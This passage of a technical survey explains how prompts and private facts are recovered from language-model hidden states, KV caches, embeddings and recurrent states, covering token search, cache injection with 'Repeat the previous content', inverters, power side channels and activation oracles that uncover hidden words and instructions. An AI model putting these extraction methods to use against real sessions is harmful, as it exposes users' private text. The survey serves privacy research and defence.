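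For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, recovery took only slightly longer from the last layer than from the first. Depth matters more for the attacks in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), which rely on how hidden states form clusters and worked better on early layers. These attacks also work on BERT, an older model in which the state at each position depends on the words on both sides. Token-by-token search fails on BERT because even the first state depends on the whole text.

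Larger models take longer, partly because their vocabularies are bigger. Nikolaou and colleagues ran SIPIT on 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts of 10 tokens for each, and again recovered every prompt. SIPIT took 112 seconds per prompt on Mistral and 549 on Llama. To recover each token, it tested about 0.2% of the model's vocabulary, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

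The 4-bit test is weaker evidence that SIPIT tolerates noise than Nikolaou and colleagues suggest. As in their collision tests, the 4 bits refer only to the weights, and nothing in the description suggests that they rounded the states before the search. SIPIT also appears to have computed its candidate states with the same 4-bit model. If so, the observed and candidate states had the same distortion, and there was hardly any mismatch to tolerate. SIPIT may not work as well on states stored at 4 bits, since von Strauss found collisions after rounding Llama's states that far.

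### Gradient search without testing tokens on the way

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, let the adjustable vector move freely for up to 2,000 steps before testing any real tokens. They then test the tokens nearest to the final vector and accept the first that reproduces the observed state. If none does, the program takes the nearest token anyway and moves on.

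The experiment used GPT-2 Small's last layer and 10-token prompts from web pages. The method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The abstract attributes the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled, and a separate test with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates recovered 84%. The more accurate setting is also partly an exhaustive search, since 10,000 candidates are about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary.

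This method is worse than SIPIT at recovering text. SIPIT recovered all of the same 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while this method's more accurate setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

The search most often failed on "the", the comma, "and" and "of", and 417 of the 542 failures were tokens that begin with a space, which in GPT-2 marks the start of a word. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the vectors for very common words lie close together, so the search must be very precise to pick the right one. It did better on names, technical terms and digits, whose vectors are farther from others. They suggest that random passwords may therefore be easier to recover than ordinary prose. They did not test this, but it fits SIPIT's faster times on random tokens. If they are right, a reconstruction that gets a few common words wrong may still have the correct account number.

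### Three ways to read a KV cache

Hidden states rarely outlast the calculation that produced them, so an investigator is more likely to have a KV cache. Luo and colleagues tried three methods, which they call inversion, collision and injection, on caches from 1,000 real chat prompts.

Inversion is plain algebra. A layer computes the value for a token by multiplying its input vector $x$ by a matrix, $v = xW_v^{\top}$. If the matrix is square and has an inverse, then

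$$x = v\,(W_v^{\top})^{-1}$$

and the same works for keys once the investigator undoes the rotation that encodes position. At the first layer, $x$ comes straight from the token's entry in the vocabulary, so a lookup finishes the job. At deeper layers, $x$ is a hidden state that already mixes in earlier words. Luo and colleagues write that turning these states into text would take a trained inverter, though a token-by-token search would also do it.

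Most recent models save memory by making keys and values much shorter than hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reduces 4,096 numbers to 1,024, so many different hidden states could produce the same key or value. Inversion failed on this model but worked on the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to a matrix of high rank relative to the hidden state, but the smaller model has the same ratio, reducing 2,048 numbers to 512, so the reason is unclear.

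Collision repeats the token-by-token search but compares cache entries instead of hidden states. It works with the cache from any single layer. Luo and colleagues rank the tokens by likelihood and test them in batches of 256. They accept a token if its distance from the observed entry is more than three standard deviations below the average for its batch. In injection, the investigator loads the cache into the model, adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content", and reads the reply.

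The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how similar two texts are in meaning and equal 1 for identical texts. Cells with three numbers show the scores for the first, middle and last layers.

| Cache from | Weights used | Inversion (first layer) | Collision, standard threshold | Collision, tuned threshold | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Same model | 1.00 | 0.45 / 0.77 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 |
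| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Same model | 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.79 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Same model | 0.07 | 0.87 / 0.65 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.89 / 0.26 / 0.76 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.09 |

With the right weights, the search's accuracy and speed depend mostly on the threshold. At three standard deviations, about 0.13% of wrong tokens pass by chance. If the correct token is 64th in the ranking, the search has to reject 63 wrong ones first, which it does without a mistake about 92% of the time. It would recover a text of 20 such tokens intact less than one time in five. A looser threshold lets more wrong tokens through, while a stricter one misses correct tokens and can slow the search. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, going from three standard deviations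 to four raised the average time from 5 to 22 seconds.

An attacker tunes the threshold by feeding known text to the model and measuring how far the right and wrong tokens usually lie from the observed entry. Anyone with a copy of the model can do this. Luo and colleagues developed a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache to block all three methods.

Injection is quick because it needs only one reply, but it requires the cache for all layers and recovers only approximate content. It resembles Xu and colleagues' revived phone sessions, and in both the model can make things up. It may be most useful for suggesting a text that the investigator can then test with a re-run. Luo and colleagues also expect injection to work when the serving software has deleted less important cache entries to save space, which makes exact matching fail.

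### How a failed recovery shows itself

When a recovery succeeds, the mismatch between observed and recomputed states is about as small at every position as it was on known text. If something goes wrong, the positions where the mismatch grows depend on the cause.

After a wrong token, the search computes every later candidate from the wrong text, so even correct tokens stop matching well. Słowikowski and Majewski added up the mismatch along each prompt. For perfect recoveries, the total stayed near $10^{-11}$ to the end. For the others, it jumped at the first wrong token, kept rising, and finished about ten orders of magnitude higher. An investigator can use the jump to locate the error without knowing the true text, then go back and test the rest of the vocabulary at that position.

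This signal is an ordinary re-run check that a user of any of these methods can calculate for each token they accept, so Słowikowski and Majewski seem wrong to describe it as something SIPIT loses by testing tokens along the way. The contrast will also be smaller outside the laboratory, since different hardware or software will raise the mismatch for correct text well above $10^{-11}$.

With the wrong model, the mismatch is large from the first position. The last row of the table shows this for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. Luo and colleagues describe the difference between these models as one of architecture, but the two have nearly the same design and the same vector sizes. They differ because Meta trained them separately. The search runs without a software error but produces nonsense, so vectors of the right length do not prove that the investigator has the right weights.

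Reconstructions are more likely to mislead when the target is a fine-tuned version of the model whose weights the attacker has. Luo and colleagues used the public weights of Llama to attack LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled, a version that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning. With the tuned threshold, the attack scored 0.89 at the first layer but only 0.26 at the middle layer, lower than with the standard threshold. Their description of the attack as highly effective is therefore fair for the first layer but not for the middle one. Because the search tries likely tokens first, the wrong ones it accepts will tend to be plausible words, and a bad reconstruction may read well. An investigator who isn't sure of the exact version should start with the first layer and judge the result by its mismatch rather than its fluency.

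Rounding produces a moderate mismatch at every position, without a sudden jump. The best candidate no longer fits much better than the second best, and at some positions several tokens may fit equally well. Testing the whole vocabulary and keeping more than one candidate can help, because a wrong choice will usually fit worse at the next position.

Running the correct text through the correct model can still produce the wrong cache if the model doesn't process the text the way it did originally. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that, when it generates a token, also takes in the hidden state from the previous token. Feeding the finished text back in the ordinary way leaves out those hidden states, so the cache comes out different. Replaying the text one token at a time fixes this. Three or four passes over the whole text come close, though this was tested only on four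 maths answers averaging 420 tokens.

Missing positions are the hardest problem. Suppose the first state in the toy example is gone, leaving only 3 and 3.25. The investigator must try all nine pairs for the first two tokens, and two of them, "c a" and "b b", give a second state of 3. The third state shows that the pair is "c a", because no token after "b b" gives 3.25. In GPT-2, one missing state means trying up to 2.5 billion pairs, and each additional consecutive missing state multiplies that number by 50,257. Trying the most likely candidates first shortens the search a lot for ordinary prose but hardly at all for a password. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses the same difficulty as a protection, dividing the positions among several companies so that none of them can run the search.

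The first layer of a KV cache is an exception because its keys and values depend only on the token and its position. The investigator can therefore identify each surviving token separately, and a gap in the cache prevents recovery of only the tokens inside it.

Losing the order of the states hinders recovery much less than losing the states themselves. Only one state in a shuffled set depends on a single token, so the investigator can compare each candidate for the first token with every state, remove the state that matches, and repeat the process for the next token. If someone has also shuffled the numbers within each state, the investigator can sort the numbers in both the candidate's state and the observed state before comparing them. With both kinds of shuffling, Thomas and colleagues still recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts perfectly, depending on the model and layer.

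Tokens at missing positions also leave traces in later states. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a test system for reusing pieces of cache, placed a family name before a passage, kept only the cache for the passage, and asked the model about it. The model sometimes produced the name, although the passage did not contain it. A name counted as leaked if it appeared in any of three attempts, so the result does not measure how reliably a name can be recovered. But it shows that a later part of a cache can reveal something from an earlier part that the investigator never had.

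## Recovering content from one vector or a fixed-size memory

The token-by-token search needs a state for every position. Some investigators have less, such as a single hidden state from the end of a prompt, or a recurrent state in which hundreds of tokens are stored together in the same fixed set of numbers. They can't test one token at a time, so they usually train a second program to recover the text, or some fact about it, from the state. To get training examples, they run known texts through the model and save the resulting states.

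### Probing one state for earlier tokens

The simplest such program is a linear probe. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get one score for each vocabulary entry, then predicts the entry with the highest score. Given the state at "Friday" in "The meeting moved to Friday", a probe for the previous token should output "to".

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes like this on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, the next one and each of the three before it. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually from layer to layer. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", it collapsed within the early layers for both "Star" and "Wars". The same happened at the last token of words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern",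 which in Llama-2 becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, and think the model is replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

The probes showed no such collapse at the first and middle tokens of the same names, and at names only one token long they still identified the previous token nearly every time. This suggests that the collapse was not caused by training the probes on too few names.

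"Erasure" is a bit strong, because a linear probe finds only information that a single matrix multiplication can extract, and the injectivity theorem gives good reason to think that prompts with different names still have different states. If a state represents the film series, a reader that recognises it can write down both words of its name. Names the model has never learned are harder. Feucht and colleagues tested only well-known names, which leaves open what happens with people who aren't famous, who are often the ones an investigator cares about.

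Information about the previous token also fades near the top of the network. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, probed a 12-layer transformer for the previous token and measured the loss, which is lower when the probe gives the right token a higher probability. The loss was 2.16 at layer 10, a typical probability of about 12% for the right token, and rose to 3.98, or about 2%, by layer 12. Guessing the previous token from the current one alone gives a loss of 5.24, or about 0.5%, so layer 12 still held some information about the previous token.

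Kim's explanation is that a hidden state both stores context for later tokens and predicts the next token, and that prediction takes over in the last layers. To test this, Kim built models with separate states for storage and prediction. In one of them, the loss for the storage states was still only 2.03 at the twelfth and last storage layer, while the loss for the prediction states rose to 4.45. These were small models trained from scratch for the experiment, so the exact layers won't carry over to larger ones. Still, an investigator who wants to recover earlier words and can choose which layer to save should probably avoid the top one.

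A state also contains information about words that haven't been written yet, which can mislead an investigator. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, took single hidden states from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and transplanted them into unrelated prompts. For example, a state from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" might make the model continue an unrelated prompt with "New York City". With a specially trained prompt to receive the state, they could predict the token after next more than 48% of the time at the best layers, compared with 20% for a baseline that uses only the preceding token. They tested only cases in which the model had guessed the next token correctly, so the figure for all text would probably be lower. But anyone who extracts "New York" from a state should ask whether the user typed it or the model was about to. (The same kind of transplant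 is the basis of several verbalisers, which the next section covers.)

### How inverters learned to write whole texts

An inverter tries to recover the whole text. The idea comes from work on text embeddings, in which a specialised model turns each text into a single vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search systems store millions of these vectors, and many companies have assumed that nobody could turn them back into text.

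Early attacks recovered only an unordered set of words. GEIA, which *ctELM* (2026) describes in its history of the field, trained a model to write out the sentence one token at a time. Then in 2023 Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which adds a loop of corrections. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied it to newer commercial embedding models, and their account shows what the training involves:

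1. The attacker embeds a large collection of texts, in this case 8.8 million short web passages, to get pairs of text and vector.
2. An inverter learns to go from vector to text. A small network converts the vector into 16 artificial token vectors, and a language model with 220 million parameters takes these as input and writes a first guess.
3. A second model, the corrector, learns to improve guesses. Its input is the guess, the guess's own embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two.
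4. During an attack, the program embeds each new guess and corrects it again, until the embedding stops getting closer to the target.

The loop is a re-run check built into the search. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, training on five graphics cards took about 13 hours for the inverter and 48 for the corrector.

In their best setting, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Elaasar and Lopes got much lower rates on texts of 60 to 80 characters, ignoring differences in capitals and surrounding spaces:

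| Exact recovery (%) | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and used different texts from the 2023 work, so their lower rates don't show that newer embeddings are safer. They also didn't test the attack with shuffled embeddings, which would have shown how much the inverter can guess. It couldn't guess a whole 70-character question from nothing, but many of the health questions probably follow a pattern like "What are the symptoms of...", so it would need the vector for only a few words. They did not measure how often those words were right when the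 rest was wrong.

The attacker here only needs to be able to embed texts with the embedding model, which any paying customer can do, and doesn't need its weights. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two newer methods that need less preparation. ALGEN trains its text generator on the attacker's own embedding model, then uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. Zero2Text does no training beforehand. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model to find which ones come closest to the leaked vector. Both methods still need access to the victim's embedding model.

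### Inverting a language model's hidden state

A language model's last hidden state is less suited to reconstruction than a text embedding. Developers train embedding models to represent a whole text, but a language model's last hidden state only has to help predict what comes next.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained inverters on such states. They ran 640,000 Wikipedia passages, each 16 tokens long in the main experiments, through a model and saved the state of each passage's last token at one layer. A small network, the adapter, converts this state into several artificial token vectors. An unmodified language model takes these vectors as input and writes out the text. Training took seven hours on two graphics cards. An inverter is quick to use because it writes the text in one pass, without any search.

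The main measure is ROUGE-1, the share of words that two texts have in common, in any order. The average score at each model's best layer was 0.64 for Gemma-7B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B, 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B. These scores are better than they may seem for one vector, but the reconstructions are far from transcripts. For example, "The meeting shifted to Monday" would score 0.6 as a reconstruction of "The meeting moved to Friday", even though it gets the day wrong.

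The models ranked differently on a second measure, in which another language model judged whether the reconstructions kept the names and other key entities. Gemma scored lowest, at 0.64, although its reconstructions shared the most words with the originals, and Mistral scored highest, at 0.75. Word overlap is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a method recovers names.

Recovery of exact words fell for passages longer than 16 tokens, while the topic survived better. Storage space can't be the problem at these lengths, though Zhao and colleagues describe the last state as an information bottleneck. Sixteen tokens need only about 270 of the 65,536 bits in a Llama-3.1-8B state, and collision tests by Nikolaou and colleagues suggest the state still contains the missing words in a form the adapter hasn't learned to extract. Using a larger language model to write out the text didn't help.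 On the same Mistral states, a decoder with 72 billion parameters scored 0.51 and one with 3 billion scored 0.52.

An investigator with a list of suspected texts can run each one through the model and see whose last state comes closest to the one they have, without using an inverter. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tried this with 500 candidate texts and a middle layer of Mistral-7B. For the simpler kinds of noise, the nearest state belonged to the right text in 93 to 95% of cases, even after Bell added enough noise to ruin the model's predictions. The method works for questions such as whether the model had read a particular leaked memo, but it can't find a text that isn't on the list.

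Having more states helps a great deal. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained an inverter on the states at all positions, treating them as a foreign language to translate. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, it reached a token-matching score of 81.6 out of 100. Their attacker doesn't have the weights but can submit texts and observe the states, like an outside auditor who receives hidden states for safety checks. Accuracy can fall if the attacker's training texts don't resemble the victim's.

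How much an attack recovers also depends on the kind of text, so a recovery rate for one kind of document doesn't reliably predict the rate for another. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) tested an inversion attack on GPT-2 split between two machines, where the attacker sees the states that pass from one to the other. The attack recovered every token of clinical notes written to a template, but only 65% of code and 63% of Wikipedia text.

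| Method | What it works from | What the investigator needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token probe | One hidden state | States of known texts, from the same model and layer | One nearby token |
| Vec2text | One embedding | The ability to embed millions of texts, and each new guess | A short text, sometimes exact |
| ALGEN | One embedding | A few leaked vectors and queries to the embedding model | Approximate text |
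| Zero2Text | One embedding | Queries during the attack, but no training | Approximate text |
| Zhao and colleagues' inverter | One hidden state | Several hundred thousand pairs of text and state | Approximate content |
| Comparison with a list | One hidden state | The states of all the candidate texts | The closest candidate |
| Dong and colleagues' inverter | States at every position | States of similar texts, but no weights | Most of the tokens |

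### The retrodictor proposal

Developers can influence a model without text by adding a vector to its hidden states or by giving it a soft prompt, which is a series of trained vectors used in place of words. Nobody can read these vectors directly. A proposed tool called a retrodictor would look for an ordinary text prompt that has the same effect.

The first stage of training is ordinary prediction in reverse. The developer shows the retrodictor passages from a large collection of text and trains it to produce what came before each one. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *PTP*. They had a model generate sequences starting from each token in its vocabulary, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a new model from scratch on the reversed sequences. After further training on reversed pairs of prompts and replies, the new model takes a single reply and writes a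 prompt that might have produced it. This method requires only text that the original model has written, not its weights or hidden states.

Many prompts can lead to similar replies, so Suhail and colleagues aim for one that would work, which may not be the one the user typed. The second stage of the retrodictor is meant to narrow this down by matching activations. Let $s$ be the observed text, $p$ the hidden condition that came before it, and $A(s \mid p)$ the model's hidden states while it processes $s$ under that condition. The retrodictor should find a text prompt $\hat{p}$ that minimises

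$$\lVert A(s \mid \hat{p}) - A(s \mid p) \rVert^2$$

This is easy to write down but hard to train. The retrodictor has to output discrete tokens, and gradients don't pass through the choice of tokens, so the developer can't directly calculate how to adjust it. Reinforcement learning can get around this by rewarding prompts that match well, but it requires trying a great many prompts. Vec2text avoids the problem because each of its training examples includes the correct text, which doesn't exist for a steering vector.

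If the retrodictor and the model it studies are the same network, training the retrodictor also changes the activations it is trying to match. A separate retrodictor still works only for the model whose activations it learned to match. The prompt that matches best may also be unreadable, like the gibberish that scored well in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A retrodictor's output would be good evidence about the effect of a hidden condition but much weaker evidence about any original wording.

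### Decay and overwriting in a recurrent state

A recurrent state has far more room than a single hidden state, but every new token changes it. Fu and colleagues give the update for one attention-like unit, or head, of a gated delta layer, the type of recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models:

$$S' = \alpha (I - \beta k k^{\top}) S + \beta k v^{\top}$$

$S$ is the old state, a 128 by 128 matrix, and $S'$ is the new one. The new token supplies a unit-length key $k$ and a value $v$. $\beta$ sets the strength of the write, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old matrix is left. This is the update from the first section with the correction $u = \beta(v - \alpha S^{\top}k)$ written out.

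The term $I - \beta k k^{\top}$ does the overwriting. Suppose there is no decay and $\beta$ is 1. If a new token has the same key as an old one, the new value completely replaces the old one. If the keys are at right angles, the old value is unchanged. Most pairs of keys are somewhere in between. For example, if the old key is (1, 0) and the new key is (0.6, 0.8), reading the matrix with the old key afterwards gives 0.64 times the old value plus 0.6 times the new one. A head with 128 dimensions has room for at most 128 keys at right angles to each other, so in any text longer than 128 tokens some values must mix in this way.

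Decay shrinks everything in the matrix, regardless of key. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.99, a trace falls to $0.99^{100}$, or 37% of its original size, after 100 tokens, and to 0.004% after 1,000. With $\alpha$ at 0.999, 37% remains after 1,000 tokens. Because $\alpha$ varies from token to token, finding out how long a fact will last requires an experiment.

### Reading private facts from a small sample

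Fu and colleagues tested two small hybrid models. Granite-4.0-H-350M has a recurrent state of about 5.5 million numbers in its state-space layers. Qwen3.5-2B has about 4.7 million in 18 gated delta layers, a different kind of recurrent layer, and also has six ordinary attention layers. The observer gets only part of the recurrent state and never the KV cache from the attention layers.

The Granite experiment used 128 invented people, with two chat sessions for each. Every session contained a private "condition" with four possible values, and a rule for which of four replies the model should give to the word PING. Linear classifiers trained on 96 of the people were tested on the other 32, whose sessions also used different wording. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

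The observer saw 8,192 randomly chosen numbers, 0.149% of the state. Fu and colleagues rounded each number to an 8-bit code and showed the observer only the count of ones in the code, from 0 to 8. They repeated the experiment with new people and a new choice of numbers. The classifiers identified the condition in 68.8% of test sessions in one run and 82.8% in the other, and the reply rule in 100% in both. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the counts cut accuracy to about 52% for the condition and 90% for the reply rule. When Fu and colleagues used the training data to choose the most informative numbers, 32 of them were enough to identify the condition 75% of the time.

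The perfect score for the rule is less impressive because the researchers copied the state after the user had sent PING and just before the model replied, when the rule was about to determine the next word. The most informative numbers for the rule were mostly in the last two recurrent layers, where one would expect the model to prepare its reply. The most informative numbers for the condition were spread over 14 layers in the first run.

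The Qwen experiment doesn't have this problem because the copy was made before any questions were asked. Each run used 384 people for training and 128 for testing, and every prediction used the same sample of 8,192 numbers, 0.174% of the state. The "vault word" is a second private fact, and there are now three reply rules.

| Target | Guessing (%) | Run 1 (%) | Run 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 25 | 83.6 | 89.1 |
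| Vault word | 25 | 43.0 | 33.6 |
| Condition and vault word together | 6.25 | 36.7 | 29.7 |
| Reply to PING | 25 | 50.0 | 47.7 |
| Reply to STATUS | 25 | 43.0 | 43.8 |
| Reply to VERIFY | 25 | 35.2 | 40.6 |
| All three replies together | 1.6 | 7.8 | 10.2 |

An investigator can recover only the condition with much confidence. The other results are clearly better than guessing, but the classifier gets the vault word wrong more often than right.

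In a further test, Fu and colleagues fixed the size of the sample using the condition, the vault word and the PING rule, and only then looked at the labels for the other two rules. Accuracy was 36.7% for STATUS and 35.2% for VERIFY, so a sample chosen for one purpose can contain a little information about others.

Invented people are useful here because the researchers know every fact and can change one while keeping the rest of the session fixed. Four-way labels make scoring simple, but picking one of four options takes only two bits of information, and the classifier is given the options in advance, along with hundreds of labelled examples that cover every possible answer. A real investigator rarely knows that a password is one of four words. The experiments show that private facts affect the recurrent state in a consistent way that carries over to new people and new wording. Fu and colleagues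 did not try to recover an arbitrary name, number or sentence from that state, so their results don't show that anyone can.

### After the conversation moves on

To see how long the traces last, Fu and colleagues trained classifiers on Qwen states from the start of the conversation and applied them, unchanged, after 4, 12 and 24 further turns about public matters. After 24 turns, when the sessions were about 947 tokens long, the classifiers still identified the condition in 42.2% of cases and the reply rule in 45.3%.

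The control sessions had the same public conversation and the same number of tokens, but a different condition and none of the original rules. Scored against the original facts, they gave 21.1% and 25.8%, about what guessing would give, so the later conversation alone can't explain the result. Because the state keeps changing, a classifier trained on later states might do better, so 42.2% is probably a low estimate of what someone could recover.

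If $\alpha$ were 0.99 throughout, a trace from the first token would be down to 0.007% by then. Some heads presumably decay much more slowly. But this experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. Qwen's six attention layers still had the private text in their KV cache, so later tokens could have retrieved the facts from there and written them into the recurrent state again. If that happened, the facts would fade faster in a session whose cache had lost its early entries.

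A separate experiment tested whether the recurrent state affects what the model does next. Fu and colleagues took pairs of sessions that differed in the rule for VERIFY and copied the recurrent state from one (the donor) into the other, leaving the KV cache unchanged. They then sent the query and compared the model's scores for the two possible replies. In all 384 pairs, the scores shifted towards the donor's reply. The shift averaged 1.81 on the model's logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds of the donor's reply over the original by about six. Copying a session's own state back into it changed nothing. The shift fell from 2.28 at the start to 1.59 after 24 public turns.

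Replacing only the last six recurrent layers gave nearly the full effect, at 1.76. A shift in the odds doesn't always change the reply, since the KV cache still contains the original rule and may outweigh the replaced state. But the experiment shows that the model uses information that the classifiers detected in its recurrent state.

### Attributes that nobody stated

Fu and colleagues also tried to infer personal attributes from SynthPAI, a public collection of 7,823 comments by 300 synthetic authors. The classifiers used 8,192 numbers from Qwen's state, this time with their actual values, and were tested only on authors left out of their training data. Their age estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median age. The estimates were within five years for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for the median. Predictions of sex, relationship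 status and level of education were also more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

This is closer to a real attack than the vault word, because the attacker can train on one group of people and apply the result to strangers. But the people are still synthetic. If the language model that wrote their comments exaggerated how 60-year-olds write, for example, the attack would be less accurate on real users.

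### Leakage through power

In the last group of experiments, the observer has no direct access to the state. A chip's power draw depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, so someone who measures the power may learn about the state without reading any memory.

In the first experiment, Fu and colleagues programmed a test chip to perform one operation, reading from a Qwen recurrent state, and recorded its power draw over many repetitions. The chip performed the same steps in the same order for every person. Using power traces recorded for 64 new people, classifiers correctly identified the condition for 51 and the vault word for 49. In the control recordings, a public state replaced the private one, and the counts fell to 11 and 25.

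The control's count of 25 is suspiciously high, since guessing would give about 16. The control still used each person's own query and key, which also depend on the private text, so Fu and colleagues repeated the test with the same query and key for everyone. The counts were then 51 and 42 with the private state, against 18 and 15 in the control, which is good evidence that the recurrent state itself leaks. The attacker needs physical access to the chip and many repeated measurements. A test chip doing one operation is also much less noisy than a server running a whole model.

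The second experiment took a different route and used an A100, an ordinary data-centre graphics card. Granite-4.0-H-Tiny is a mixture-of-experts model that uses six sub-networks, or experts, for each token at every layer. The recurrent state affects which six it picks, even when the new text is public. Fu and colleagues ran the private session in a batch with 15 copies of a public session, all processing the same eight public tokens. The copies all use the same experts, so any others that the private session needs add work and make the batch take longer. The card's power draw drops when the batch finishes, which shows how long it took.

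The attacker measures this delay with four different public sessions and feeds the results to a classifier trained to predict age. When only the recurrent state came from the private session, the estimates for 60 authors were off by 7.78 years on average, compared with 11.33 for guessing the median. Using the model's exact choice of experts instead of the power readings reduced the error only to 7.56 years, so the power readings lost little accuracy. The attack took about five minutes per person.

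A more realistic version kept each session's complete cache, and a single account without special privileges sent the public text and read the power use. The error rose to 9.64 years, only 1.7 years better than guessing the median. The attack also requires an unusually permissive service that lets one account add text to other people's sessions without seeing the replies. Power use does leak information, but for now it gives a poor estimate of a person's age. Chips also give off electromagnetic signals, which may be easier to exploit on small devices and are discussed in the section on protecting stored states.

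## Having a language model describe an activation

A verbaliser describes a hidden state in ordinary language or answers questions about it, whereas an inverter returns its best guess at the original text. An investigator can therefore ask a verbaliser which language the user wrote in without training a probe for that one question. A verbaliser may also reveal things the text never stated, such as a secret word the model was trained to hide. However, its output is just as fluent when it is wrong.

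### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model whose states they wanted to read. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each hidden state, and the question. For example, the prompt for the last two layer-18 states of "The meeting moved to Friday" could be "Layer 18: ? ? Does this text mention a weekday?", where the first two question marks are the placeholders.

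After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each observed state $v_i$ to the oracle's own state $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

This rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ without changing its direction. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v_i$ is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). An earlier method, LatentQA, replaced the placeholder's vector. Karvonen and colleagues switched to adding because replacement made the vectors grow too large during training.

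The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the model has a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about it, sometimes using only the states from the conversation after the prompt. The second kind turns seven standard classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, the oracle gets the states of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and must produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. For example, given the states at "to Friday" and asked for the previous three tokens, it should answer "The meeting moved". This third task makes the oracle partly an inverter, and its examples can come from any unlabeled text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one H100 chip.

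Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the oracles could uncover hidden information. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had been fine-tuned to play Taboo, giving hints about a word without saying it. Although the oracle had never received states from a fine-tuned model before, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed hidden instructions written in base64, a standard encoding, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

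A third test used facts that existed only in a model's weights. The researchers invented 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food, and fine-tuned models on their biographies. They ran a prompt like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle what this person likes to eat. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a copy with no oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though for this model the choice of training tasks made no clear difference. These scores are low, but the facts were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training. The fine-tuned models' recall was also rather brittle, as they answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

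An oracle often answers even when it has little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the wording of an answer doesn't show how certain it is, and mentions a test of the released Qwen3 oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree is a partial remedy. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried better conversational data and states from more layers, but describe the gains in capability as marginal.

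### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody can write an answer key for everything a hidden state contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by translating the state into words and back again. Their verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. It takes one hidden state in place of a token and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the state, reads the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average squared error

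$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

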